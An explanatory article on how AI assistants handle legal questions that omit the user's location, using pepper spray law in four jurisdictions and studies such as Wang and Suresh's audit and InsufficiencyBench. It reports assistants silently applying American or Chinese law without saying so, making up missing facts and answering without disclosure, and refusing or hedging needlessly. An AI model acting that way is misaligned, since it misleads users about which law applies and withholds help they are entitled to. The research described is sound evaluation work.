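# Legal questions asked without a location: asking, listing several jurisdictions, or assuming one

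## Why a legal question without a location has several answers

People sometimes ask AI assistants whether everyday things are legal without saying where they are. For example, someone might ask, "Is it legal to carry pepper spray?" In England, carrying it is a crime. In Germany, a fourteen-year-old may carry it if the can has the right mark. California and New York both permit it, with different limits. Without the person's location, an assistant could state all four rules correctly but could not determine which one applies.

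A jurisdiction is a territory with its own law on the matter in question, such as a country, state or city. A legal question is missing its location when the answer depends on the jurisdiction and nothing in the conversation identifies it. This is one way a question can be underspecified, meaning that it omits a fact needed for a correct answer. The assistant can then ask where the user is, describe the law in several places, or pick one place and answer for that, but each option has drawbacks.

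### Pepper spray in four places

England has the simplest rule. *Firearms Act 1968, Section 5* (1968), as it stood on 8 August 2026, requires a person to have written permission from the Secretary of State, a government minister, to possess, buy or acquire any weapon "designed or adapted for the discharge of any noxious liquid, gas or other thing". A can of pepper spray made for self-defence fits that description, though the section does not name pepper spray. Possession alone is an offence, so keeping a can at home without permission is as unlawful as carrying one.

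In Germany, anyone aged 14 or over may buy, possess and carry an irritant spray that bears the approval mark of the national metrology institute (PTB) or the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). Possessing an unmarked one is a criminal offence. This was the position in January 2025, according to *Waffenkalender 2025*, a weapons law guide for the police of Germany's most populous state (Ministerium des Innern des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2025). The mark certifies that the spray poses no danger to health and has a limited range and spraying time, according to the passage of the federal Weapons Act reprinted by Händlerbund, a trade association for online retailers. A spray sold for defence against animals is not a weapon under the Act, so neither the mark nor the age limit applies to it, although it may contain much the same irritant.

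California limits who may carry pepper spray and how large the can may be. Section 22810 of the state's Penal Code, which treats pepper spray as a form of tear gas, allows any person to buy, possess or use it solely for self-defence, according to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). The section excludes people convicted of a felony (a serious crime) or an assault, people addicted to narcotics and, as a general rule, minors. The can must be an aerosol of at most 2.5 ounces net weight, about 70 grams. FindLaw's copy of the section and BSIS, the state bureau that licenses security guards, both give that limit. The legislature last amended the section in 2011, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22810* (2026).

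New York's rule is more detailed. New York State Senate's *Section 265.20 Exemptions* lists exceptions to the state's weapons offences, including one for a "pocket sized" spray held by someone aged 18 or over with no felony or assault conviction. That person may use it only where the law would justify physical force. The section gives no measurement for "pocket sized". New York Courts' *Is pepper spray legal in New York?* refers readers to separate state regulations for the maximum volume and the permitted ingredient. Only licensed firearms dealers, pharmacists and vendors with state police approval may sell the spray, with a limit of two cans per customer, and the buyer must prove their age and sign a sworn statement about past convictions. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the penal law* (2025), a bill that reached third reading, the last stage before a vote in that chamber, would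 allow other sellers and cap the spray's strength. Anyone answering for New York has to check whether it has become law.

Suppose a thirty-year-old with a clean record has a two-ounce can of American self-defence spray in a coat pocket. The can is lawful in California, and it is lawful in New York if it meets the regulations on volume and ingredient. In Germany it is a prohibited weapon because it lacks a PTB or BKA mark. In England it is prohibited with or without a mark.

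Which other facts matter also depends on the location. In Germany, the answer depends on the user's age and the mark. In California, it depends on the weight of the can and the user's criminal record. In England, no further facts change the answer for an ordinary member of the public. So there is little point in asking about age or convictions before knowing the location.

### Ways of replying to the bare question

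An assistant that receives the pepper-spray question and nothing else might reply:

> Which country are you in? If it is the United States, I also need the state, because the limits differ.

This is a clarifying question, which the assistant asks to get the missing fact before answering in full. The user has not yet learned anything new about the law, except perhaps that it varies.

The assistant might instead set out what it has:

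> In England, possessing pepper spray without government authority is an offence. In Germany, possession is legal from age 14 if the can bears an official test mark. Adults in California may carry up to 2.5 ounces for self-defence, and adults in New York may carry a pocket-sized can that meets state rules. Both states exclude people with a felony or assault conviction.

A multi-jurisdiction answer names two or more jurisdictions and gives the law in each, as this one does. A user in Munich can pick out the relevant sentence, but a user in Toronto learns only that the law differs from place to place.

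Or the reply might be short and confident:

> Yes. An adult with no felony or assault conviction may carry up to 2.5 ounces for self-defence.

This is an accurate summary of California law, but it is also a silent default, meaning that the assistant applies one jurisdiction's law without telling the user it has assumed that jurisdiction. The ounces and the word "felony" are clues that the rule is American, but a reader needs some knowledge of the field to notice them. A reader in London who missed them and followed the advice would commit an offence.

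With two more sentences the same content becomes a different kind of reply:

> I am assuming you are in California, where an adult with no felony or assault conviction may carry up to 2.5 ounces for self-defence. The answer may be no elsewhere, so it would help to know if I have the wrong place.

Here the assistant still applies one jurisdiction's law, but it tells the user which one it has assumed. This gives the Londoner a better chance of catching a wrong guess, though it doesn't make the guess more likely to be right.

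A reply can also give a generic answer, which states general principles without naming a jurisdiction. An example is "It depends on local law; many places allow pepper spray but limit who may carry it." This is hard to fault but doesn't help the user much, because they wanted to know whether pepper spray is allowed where they live.

Real replies mix these forms. An assistant may answer for California and then ask for the location, or give a generic answer with two countries as examples. Researchers therefore need rules for sorting replies, and their categories do not always match the ones above. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked chatbots about public rules and services without naming a country. An annotator then labelled each reply by the country whose rules it mainly applied, or as "multiple" or "generic". Under their coding rules, a reply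 that "most countries use a progressive income-tax schedule with brackets and deductions" is generic, while one that gives American and Chinese tax brackets side by side is multiple. A reply belongs to a single country if it names that country or mentions an institution specific to it, such as the IRS, the US tax agency. The scheme does not separate a silent default from a stated assumption, since both apply one country's law, so a reply counted as American may or may not have told the user that it was assuming American law. The scheme also has no separate label for a clarifying question.

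### When the place matters, and how precisely

Many legal questions can be answered without knowing the user's location. Nobody needs to say where they live to learn that burglary is illegal, and a general explanation of how criminal and civil cases differ will serve in most countries. In other cases, the user has already indicated the country, for example by mentioning the IRS or Britain's tax authority, HMRC. Asking for the location in any of these cases is over-asking, which means asking for information when the answer does not depend on it or the conversation already gives it.

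Two questions on the same subject can differ in whether the answer the user needs depends on location. "Is it legal to drive drunk?" has the same short answer nearly everywhere, but the answer to "How much can I drink and still drive?" varies because legislatures set different limits.

At the other end are matters that each state organises for itself. Wang and Suresh include taxes, labour protections, public healthcare, education, pensions and administrative complaints among them, and they wrote 60 short prompts on such topics. To remove any sign of location, they had to cut local terminology and the names of countries, statutes and agencies. They warn that the resulting prompts, bare noun phrases such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", are not a representative sample of what people ask when they want help. Real users probably leave more clues, so a missing location may be rarer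 than one would expect from a list of location-dependent topics.

How precise the location must be depends on which level of government makes the rule. For pepper spray in England, the country is enough because one section of one Act contains the rule. A user who said only "Britain" would get the same answer, since the section also applies in Scotland, where the Scottish Ministers give the authority. "The United States" is not enough, as the two state laws above show.

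Germany falls in between. Federal law sets the age limit and requires the mark, so knowing the country is enough to tell whether a person may own the can and, in general, carry it. But the Ministerium des Innern des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen also lists bans on carrying weapons at public events such as festivals, sports fixtures and markets, and on long-distance trains and in their stations. State governments may add weapon-free zones, as North Rhine-Westphalia first did in December 2021. All these bans have exceptions, but the answer for a user who asks about taking a spray to a street festival in Cologne still depends on more than the country.

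Sometimes the answer depends on the city as well as the state. The New York section that exempts pepper spray also has handgun rules that differ inside New York City. A manufacturer that wants to move pistols into, out of or within the city needs the consent of the city's police commissioner, as well as meeting the conditions that apply elsewhere in the state. SABRE, a manufacturer and so a weak authority on law, says in *Pepper Spray Laws by State* that some American cities as well as states restrict pepper spray, and suggests that buyers ask the local police.

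The relevant law is also not always that of the place where the user is. Someone in Los Angeles who is packing for a week in London needs English law, and a mother in Manchester whose son is studying in Berlin needs German law. For online orders, the destination matters, so SABRE will not ship pepper spray to a state that restricts it, wherever the customer is. Language is a poor guide to location because, as Wang and Suresh point out, immigrants, international students and diaspora communities often write in the language they find most comfortable. An assistant that reads the user's location from a device or an account can still answer for the wrong place, so it is better to ask where the user will be carrying the spray than where the user is now.

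### The four costs of a reply

Any reply to a question with a missing location has four costs, and the forms above distribute them differently.

One risk is that the answer may be wrong for the user, even if it accurately describes the law somewhere else. When an assistant assumes a location without saying so, the risk depends on how often that assumption is right. Models often apply US law to questions in English, so some users face more risk than others. Stating the assumption doesn't make it more likely to be right. Asking for the location removes most of the risk, though the assistant can still get that place's law wrong.

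The harm from a wrong answer can depend on the direction of the error. A person in England who reads "yes" and buys a can has committed an offence. A person in Germany who reads "no" goes without something they could lawfully have carried, which is usually a smaller harm, though perhaps not for someone with reason to fear an attack. In other fields, the harm is lost money or a lost claim. Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 report in the magazine CanadianSME about accountants who had to correct AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. They also cite a guide from Yerty on British employment disputes, which describes chatbots applying foreign law and missing tribunal deadlines. These reports show that the mistake happens outside research settings and that someone has to correct it, but they don't count how often it happens, and Wang and Suresh did not measure harm to users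 in their own study.

The third drawback is length. The answer above that silently assumes a jurisdiction takes 17 words, the one that states its assumption takes 40, and the one that covers four jurisdictions takes 60, or about 15 for each. At that rate, covering the fifty American states alone would take 750 words. Nearly all of them would be useless to any one reader, who would have to search for the sentence that applies.

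Finally, a clarifying question takes the user's time and can annoy them. The question is only 20 words long, but the user has to write again and wait for a second reply, and some people will give up or resent a question whose answer seems obvious to them. Because the delay affects every user, including those for whom a guess would have been right, it is easy to underrate next to a wrong answer, which does a great deal of harm but to fewer people. To compare the two, an assistant has to multiply the chance of error by its harm and weigh the result against the delay.

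## Silently assuming one jurisdiction

When a legal question doesn't give a location and the assistant answers for one jurisdiction anyway, the choice of jurisdiction may come from the model's training text, the language or wording of the question, or data the product holds about the user. Researchers have measured how often some of these defaults occur and how closely they follow the language of the question, but their causes are still mostly conjecture.

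### Where a default comes from

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next, and it learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents. If English documents about income tax usually mention the IRS, the model is likely to mention it when answering an English question about income tax, even if no programmer has written a rule telling it to assume the United States.

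Wang and Suresh offer this as one explanation for the defaults they found. They cite FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) of English web text, and Llama 3, a Meta model for which only about 8% of the training text was in other languages. These figures show that English dominates, but not how much of the English text is about American law. Wang and Suresh argue that American contexts produce a disproportionate share of the English text, which is plausible, though they did not examine any training text. For Chinese, they suggest that legal terms appear mostly alongside mainland Chinese institutions.

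Their other explanation concerns a later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its replies. Raters who live in the United States might well prefer a reply that names agencies they recognise. Wang and Suresh support this with research that found models' default opinions were closest to those of people in the United States and parts of Western Europe. That research studied opinions, not law, so it supports the explanation only by analogy. They also say that their audit cannot separate the effects of training text, ratings, translated wording and any hidden instructions that companies add.

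The question may contain cues about the user's location. If a user mentions the NHS, the assistant can answer for Britain without assuming a jurisdiction. A mention of dollars or Medicare is weaker evidence. Canadians and Australians also pay in dollars, and Australia, like the United States, has a public health insurance scheme called Medicare, so an assistant that treats either cue as proof that the user is American is still guessing.

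Some products use location data that the question doesn't contain. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may estimate a user's location from their IP address. Users can also share their device's location, but this is off by default. ChatGPT may also use saved memories to rewrite a search. For example, if a user once said they were a vegan in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants becomes a search for vegan restaurants there. OpenAI's examples are restaurants, local news and weather, so it is unclear how much these data affect answers about the law.

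ChatGPT can also keep a profile of the user. The security writer Schneier reproduces one in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*. It places the software developer Simon Willison in the United States but warns that this may be wrong if he is using a VPN, which can make a connection appear to come from another country. Willison's *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025) reports that from April 2025 ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past chats, at first only for paid accounts. If a user once asked about moving to Spain but never moved, ChatGPT may wrongly assume from those chats that they live there.

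Other products share less about the user. Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo's chat service, gives model providers the date and the user's time zone and preferred units, and shares their city only if they turn that setting on. Metric units and a Central European time zone make an American user unlikely, but they do not show whether the user is in Germany or Italy. A model can therefore receive the same question with quite different information about the user, depending on the product.

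Wang and Suresh excluded all of this by sending their prompts directly to the models rather than through a consumer app. Their results show what a model defaults to when it has no user data, though the company may still have added hidden instructions.

### The Wang and Suresh audit

The study tested four models from American companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model received the 60 prompts in English and in Mandarin Chinese, under three conditions that differed in the system prompt, which is an instruction that the operator of a service gives the model before the user's message. One condition had no system prompt, another told the model to be helpful and to answer "directly and concisely", and the third demanded a single best answer.

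Collecting one reply for each combination produced 2,520 replies. One bilingual annotator labelled them all by hand without seeing which model had written them. A second person relabelled 150 and agreed on 83.3%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect, so the labels are fairly reliable.

The table combines the results for the American and Chinese models, weighted by the number of replies. Each column covers 420 replies.

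| Law the reply mainly applies | English, no added prompt | Chinese, no added prompt | English, one answer forced | Chinese, one answer forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.6% | 1.0% | 74.5% | 2.4% |
| China | 3.6% | 51.0% | 0.7% | 53.3% |
| Another single jurisdiction | 1.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| Multiple | 46.2% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Generic | 25.5% | 35.5% | 8.3% | 42.9% |

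With no added prompt pressing them for one answer, the models applied American law in about a quarter of their replies to English prompts and compared several jurisdictions in nearly half. In Chinese, they applied Chinese law in about half their replies and compared jurisdictions in only one in eight.

Asking for one answer affected English and Chinese replies differently. In English, comparisons between jurisdictions almost disappeared, and the share of replies applying American law tripled. Another 16% chose some other single jurisdiction. Wang and Suresh do not break these down, but one prompt is about value-added tax, which the United States does not levy, so some of these replies may have chosen a country that does. In Chinese, the share applying Chinese law barely moved, and most of the lost comparisons became generic answers. Among the Chinese companies' models, the share applying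 Chinese law fell from 61.7% to 46.1%. A model can give one answer without choosing a country by stating a general principle.

The milder instruction to answer directly and concisely had little effect of this kind. The share of replies that applied a single jurisdiction's law rose from 37.1% to 38.3% in the American models and fell from 44.4% to 34.7% in the Chinese ones. Brevity alone therefore does not seem to cause the default. A question such as "Is it legal to carry pepper spray?" may push a model towards one answer much as the strict instruction did, because the user wants a yes or a no, but Wang and Suresh did not test such prompts.

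When forced to give one answer in English, the Chinese companies' models chose American law in 81.1% of replies, compared with 69.6% for the American companies' models. A developer's familiarity with its home market can't easily explain this difference. The result fits the idea that English legal vocabulary leads models to American institutions regardless of who builds them, but does not prove it.

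The models differed a good deal. Across all three conditions, GPT-5.4 applied American law in 25.0% of its English replies, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 43.3%, Llama 3.1 8B in 49.4% and Gemini 3 Flash in 53.9%. Qwen3-8B applied Chinese law in 37.8% of its Chinese replies, DeepSeek-Chat in 47.8% and Qwen3.5-9B in 68.3%. These rates include the forced condition, so the English ones are generally higher than an ordinary user would have seen. In all seven models and under each system prompt, Chinese input made Chinese law more likely and English input made American law more likely.

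Wang and Suresh found that, for the American models with no added prompt, Chinese law was 42.5 percentage points more common in Chinese than in English. They also recalculated this gap after leaving out one model or one group of topics at a time. The gap ranged from 33.3 to 54.4 points when they left out a model, but only from 41.0 to 44.0 when they left out a group of topics. This suggests that the gap depends more on the model than on the topic, such as tax or health care.

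These percentages may not apply directly to people's legal questions, because the audit's prompts are noun phrases. "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" reads like the title of an encyclopedia article, so a general or comparative reply is natural. Someone who asks whether their employer may pay them less during training wants to know the rule. For questions like that, models might assume one country more often or ask for the location more often, and the audit does not show which.

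The prompts also contained some clues about place. The Chinese versions use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and two of the English prompts spell "labor" the American way. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that the two sets differ in wording as well as language, and they claim only an association between language and default jurisdiction. Traditional characters or British spelling might have produced a somewhat different split.

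The audit also tested only two languages, so its results may not hold for others. Spanish, for example, is an official language in about twenty countries, none of which has as large a share of its speakers as mainland China has of Mandarin speakers, and the audit doesn't show which country a model would assume. Developers have since released successors to several of the seven models. Because the rates varied so much between models, the old percentages are a poor guide to the rates for the new ones. The direction of the effect is more likely to have lasted, since it was the same in every model tested.

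The labels count stated assumptions together with silent defaults, so the 23.6% for English is an upper limit on silent American defaults. They also don't separate out replies that asked where the user is. A reply that asked for the country and then gave the American rule would probably count as American.

### American defaults in replies to real questions

Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, started from messages that people had actually sent to chatbots. They collected 3,077 English queries that sought information on sensitive subjects such as money, health, relationships and the law, drawn from conversations that other researchers had gathered between 2023 and 2025. Only 247 of them, or 8%, were in the judicial and legal category. They then put the queries to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with and without web search, and had another model, GPT-5.4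 mini, score the replies on several criteria. One of these, which they call US bias, works as follows:

1. Look for an explicit sign of place in the query, such as the name of a country or state, an American tax form, or a British benefit such as Universal Credit. If there is none, the jurisdiction is unknown.
2. Look in the reply for American material presented as if it applied generally. Examples are an American regulator named as the main authority, a dollar amount given as a universal norm, or a concept from American employment law.
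3. Fail the reply if the jurisdiction is unknown and such material appears without a caveat. Pass it if the reply says prominently that the information is American or tells the user to check local rules. Also pass content that is true everywhere, such as biology.

One example is the query "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?", which doesn't indicate a country. The reply was yes, and it listed the IRS, the Army Corps of Engineers and county assessors' offices, then directed the user to the US government's jobs website.

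This rule comes closer to identifying silent defaults than Wang and Suresh's labels do, because a reply with a caveat passes. It is broader in another respect, because a mostly general answer can fail for one unexplained American reference. It also catches only American defaults, so a reply that silently applied Indian law would pass.

The three models together failed on 9.13% of queries without web search and 13.13% with it. The table separates factual queries, which a single verifiable source can answer, from analytical ones, which need comparison, judgement or advice.

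| Model | Factual, no search | Factual, with search | Analytical, no search | Analytical, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |

The type of query made little difference to the failure rate, but search had a large effect, whose direction depended on the model. Search lowered the rate for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and roughly doubled it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ceron and colleagues report that only the fall for Gemini was statistically significant. However, they tested only whether search lowered the rate, so the non-significant results for the other two models do not show that their increases were due to chance. On the analytical queries, GPT-5.4's failures rose from about 57 to about 195, an increase that is probably too large to be due to chance.

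The failure rates are too uncertain to justify two decimal places. When two of the researchers scored a sample of replies by hand, they agreed less on US bias than on any other criterion for which they report agreement, with a kappa of 0.28 before discussion and 0.40 after it. The judge model matched the final human label in 83% of the 31 replies checked for this criterion, so its 17% error rate is higher than both of the overall failure rates, 9.13% and 13.13%. Comparisons between models and settings are more reliable than the rates themselves, provided the judge makes similar mistakes in each.

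The 9% and 13% figures also don't measure how often legal questions get an answer for the wrong country. Many of the queries have nothing to do with law, such as one about foods high in protein, and others name a country. Replies to either kind are unlikely to fail, so the failure rate among questions that are missing a location is probably higher. But the researchers did not use the location of the people who wrote the queries. Many were presumably American, and a reply that silently gave them American law counted as a failure even though it was right for them.

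The two studies used different prompts, scoring and judges, which makes their points of agreement more convincing. Both found that some English replies included American law the user hadn't asked for, but a minority did so when nobody demanded a single answer. GPT-5.4, the only model in both studies, had the lowest rate of American defaults among the American companies' models in the first study and the lowest rate without search in the second.

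### Why users rarely catch the error

An answer for the wrong jurisdiction can be hard to spot because it need not be vague, inconsistent or obviously false, as wrong answers often are. The California answer to the pepper-spray question was clear and accurate, and a reader in London could have confirmed every word of it from official sources. The problem is worse in English because legal systems that use it share so many terms. A tenant in Leeds and a tenant in Los Angeles both have a landlord, a deposit and a notice period, so a paragraph about one tenant's rights can look relevant to the other.

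In *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, Ryan and Hardie, two Open University law lecturers, put six questions of the kind their English legal advice clinic receives to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Bing and Google Bard. The chatbots often used American law in their first answers, frequently without labelling it. For most questions, the lecturers had to ask whether any English law covered the problem, and the chatbots then answered on that basis. Users would only think to ask this if they had already noticed that the answer used the wrong law. These were early chatbots, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current ones, but an unlabelled American answer is no easier to recognise now.

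Fact-checking does not necessarily reveal that an answer has assumed one jurisdiction. Ceron and colleagues give "$250,000 insured", which refers to bank deposits, as an example of an American figure presented as universal. Anyone who looked it up would find that the American authorities confirm it. The study tests factual accuracy separately, by splitting a reply into claims and searching for evidence on each one, and a claim can pass such a test even if it is useless to a saver in Dublin.

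Invented sources are easier to catch than real statutes from the wrong country. Ryan and Hardie mention a civil case in Manchester in which a person without a lawyer reportedly presented fictitious cases from ChatGPT. Anyone who searches for an invented case will fail to find it, but a reader who looks up a real foreign statute will find it and must then realise that it does not apply to them.

Many people also tend to trust AI answers. In September 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults, and about half said they used AI to search for information online. Of those, 47% trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, rising to 65% of frequent users. One in eight respondents said they always or often relied on AI for legal advice. Which? did not ask about answers for the wrong country, and Wang and Suresh did not test whether users notice them. The claim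 that users rarely notice them is therefore an inference from the form of the answers, though a fairly safe one. Wang and Suresh expect the risk to be greatest for people who know little about local institutions, such as recent immigrants, who have the least to compare an answer with.

### Evidence of harm

The evidence that silent defaults occur is much stronger than the evidence that they have hurt anyone. The closest an established organisation has come to showing harm is a test that Which? ran in 2026. Its journalists put 15 common personal finance questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, and to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The answers tended to be about the United States unless the question made clear that the user was in the United Kingdom.

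The clearest example concerned travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions. ChatGPT and Gemini told the testers that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited American websites. According to Which?, British insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A traveller who had been treated a year earlier and followed the American figure might not declare the condition, and the insurer could then refuse a claim. ChatGPT's use of American websites may also help explain why search raised the rate of defaults for two models in the tests by Ceron and colleagues. If a search without a place name returns mostly American pages, the reply may repeat their rules.

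Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. OpenAI said its own tests with search turned on gave different results from those Which? described. Both points limit what the test shows about how common the problem is, but neither contradicts the claim that a British insurer's rules differ from the ones in the answers.

This was a test, though, and nobody bought a policy based on it. None of the studies here documents a case of an identified person losing money or a claim by relying on another country's law. The reports of Canadian tax errors and missed British tribunal deadlines mentioned earlier come from a trade magazine and a company with a product to sell, and they describe a type of mistake rather than a case that someone could check.

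The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that harm is rare. Someone whose insurer turns down a claim may never connect the refusal with a chatbot's answer from months before. British consumers also have little to gain from reporting such harm because, according to Which?, they cannot yet get compensation from AI companies for inaccurate advice.

### When a default makes sense

Assuming one jurisdiction gives the user a short, immediate answer, and in some services it is the best reply. If a Danish trade union runs a chatbot for its members, nearly all of them work in Denmark and expect Danish employment law. If 98 in every 100 do, asking each member where they work would delay 98 people to protect two, and those two would be worse off without the question only if the law that applies to them differed on the point they asked about. Members have in effect given their location by using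 the union's service, so the question would usually be unnecessary.

A general assistant has no such audience, and how often its guess is right depends on the user's language. Most Mandarin speakers live in mainland China, so assuming Chinese law will often be right for someone writing in Chinese, though not for a user in Taiwan or Singapore or a student in Melbourne. Most English speakers live outside the United States, but the accuracy of an American default depends on where a particular product's users are, which the company running it can estimate far better than an outsider can. Such a default could be right for most of an assistant's English-speaking users and still mislead millions of people elsewhere.

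Location data can improve the guess. If a connection comes from Manchester, English law is more likely to apply than Californian law. But the data may still be too coarse. Ryan and Hardie point out that rental law differs between Wales, Scotland, Northern Ireland and England, so knowing that a tenant is in the United Kingdom isn't enough to identify which law applies. For this reason, Which? advises people to say whether they mean England and Wales or Scotland.

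These arguments support assuming a jurisdiction more than they support leaving it unstated, since naming it takes only a few words. Leaving it unstated does the least harm when the service makes the jurisdiction obvious, as the union's chatbot does. With a general assistant, the people who get the wrong law are often newcomers, travellers and others whose situation differs from the typical user's, so a default can fail the same people every time even when its average success rate is high.

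## Whether models notice a missing location and act on it

When a user in Leeds asks a legal question without giving a location, an assistant may wrongly apply American law for several reasons. It may not notice that the location is missing, or it may notice but treat the location as unimportant. It may also answer for one place even though it could recognise, if asked, that the location matters. The user sees the same reply in each case, but fixing one of these failures may not fix another. Researchers have begun to test them separately, mostly with legal questions that omit facts of any kind or with ambiguous questions on general subjects. Their main results do not distinguish missing locations from other missing information.

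### Noticing, judging and acting

To handle a missing fact, an assistant has to notice that the conversation does not contain it, judge whether the answer depends on it, and then act on that judgement, for instance by asking for the fact or stating an assumption.

Noticing that a detail is missing is of little use unless the assistant can also judge whether it matters, because every question leaves out almost everything about the person asking. "Is it legal to carry pepper spray?" omits the user's height and job as well as their location. To recognize that the location matters, the assistant has to know that the law on pepper spray differs between places in a way that the law on burglary does not. An assistant that notices missing details but is bad at judging which ones matter will ask too many questions or attach a warning to every answer.

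An assistant can also get the first two steps right and still reply badly. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) illustrates this with made-up replies to a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating. One reply gives a single deadline as if it applied everywhere. In another, the assistant declines to give any advice about housing law, which avoids the false deadline but leaves the tenant no better informed. The paper's preferred reply explains that deadlines and remedies depend on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the court or agency that would hear the complaint.

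Some replies only partly account for a missing location. *Strategic Information Gathering in Legal AI* (Taranukhin, 2026) shows an answer to a passenger who had a delayed flight and did not say where. The answer recommends a written complaint citing "regulations like the Canadian APPR (if applicable)", meaning Canada's air passenger rules. The words "if applicable" hint that location matters, but a passenger stranded in Lisbon cannot tell from them whether the Canadian rules apply or what to cite if they do not.

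### Finding the missing facts in legal questions

*InsufficiencyBench* (2026), by Vincent, Calloway and colleagues, tests whether models can find what a legal question leaves out. It contains 58 complete questions and 144 deficient variants, each missing at least one fact that affects the outcome. Practising attorneys annotated the items, which span six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions. The complete questions serve as a check on false warnings. A model that warned of missing facts in every reply would find many real gaps, but it would also warn about questions that have none.

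The researchers sort missing facts into eight categories and three "structural failure modes", which they call switch, gating and fatal prerequisite. Judging by the names, a switch is a fact that determines which of several rules applies. A gating fact determines whether a rule applies at all, as when an overtime law covers employees but not independent contractors. A fatal prerequisite is a condition that even an otherwise strong claim must meet, such as being filed before a deadline. A missing location is most obviously a switch, since location determines whether the English or Californian rules on pepper spray apply. It can also hide a fatal prerequisite, because a tenant's claim may have expired in one state but have a year left in another.

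The main score, F2, combines two quantities. Recall is the share of the missing facts that the model identified, and precision is the share of the facts it flagged that really were missing and mattered. With P for precision and R for recall, the formula is:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model built for legal and other professional work, gives an example question about a goat that has injured two farmhands. The question omits which state's law applies and who owns the goat. The table scores three imaginary replies to it.

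| Reply | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only for the state | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Asks for the state and three irrelevant facts | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Asks for the state, the owner and six irrelevant facts | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The reply that asks eight questions scores highest, though few users would put up with that many. Chen and colleagues explain that F2 penalizes overlooking a missing fact more than mild over-flagging. That suits a test of whether models find gaps, but a high F2 does not mean a reply is pleasant or efficient to use.

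None of the ten frontier models that Vincent and colleagues tested scored above 0.46. The median recall was 0.44, so a typical model found fewer than half of the missing facts. A model with that recall could not score above 0.50 even if it never flagged an irrelevant fact. Models tended either to hedge indiscriminately or to make up the missing facts and answer without saying so. No model both identified the gaps in incomplete questions and answered complete ones directly. Hedging on everything shows poor judgment, because users can't tell from a warning on every reply whether their particular question has a gap.

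The items in Chen and colleagues' Query Sufficiency test are almost certainly the same deficient variants. There are 144 of them, the report cites *InsufficiencyBench* as the source, and three researchers worked on both projects. However, the report lists seven areas of law instead of six, and its counts add up to 135 rather than 144. Counting defamation as a tort, as lawyers commonly do, would reduce the seven areas to six but would not account for the nine missing items.

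Under the description of Query Sufficiency, a reply gets credit for identifying a missing fact if it names the fact, asks about it or makes the answer conditional on it. A clarifying question and an answer beginning "if you are in Texas" therefore score the same, so F2 doesn't measure which of them a model gives more often. The headline scores also combine jurisdiction with other missing facts, such as who owns the goat. Models might do better than average on jurisdiction, since "this depends on your state" is a stock phrase in American legal writing, but the pooled scores don't show whether they do.

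The ceiling of 0.46 may also be less certain than it looks. In its main results, *Thomson* combines Query Sufficiency with a test about overruled cases into one "Robustness" score. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.2 out of 100 on this combined measure. If the measure is a plain average of the two tests, the model must have scored at least 56 on missing facts, because the highest possible score on the other test is 100. Differences in the model, prompt or judge might explain the gap between the two reports.

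Models do no better with Chinese questions. *LexPilot* (2026) tests three advanced models on civil disputes described by laypeople who leave out essential details. The models told the user that details were missing in only 4.2–7.3% of cases. They predicted the verdict outright in 34.4–41.3%, and in another 19.7–32.0% they gave generic advice without discussing how the missing details might matter. These details were facts about the disputes, not their location. The warning rates look much worse than a recall of 0.44, partly because *LexPilot* counts only explicit warnings, whereas F2 also credits conditional answers.

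A longer conversation does not solve the problem by itself. *DLawBench* (2026) tests models on multi-turn legal consultations. In its results, GLM-5.1 included 76.6% of the relevant facts in its final memo but scored only 0.360 for making the key follow-up enquiries and checks. A model can therefore collect many facts from a client who volunteers them and still lack a decisive one.

### Recognising ambiguity without acting on it

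*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) used the same questions to test whether models notice ambiguity and whether they act on it. The 1,000 general-knowledge questions came from an existing dataset, and 575 were ambiguous while 425 were clear. Some of the ambiguity involved place. For example, "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" has different answers in the United States and Britain.

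The researchers asked ten models to answer the questions, and in a separate prompt asked them only whether each question was ambiguous. They then used another model, GPT-5 nano, to check each answer for a clarifying question or a refusal.

Most models identified roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked about ambiguity, but when asked for an answer, they typically answered more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but in at most about 5% of replies to ambiguous questions.

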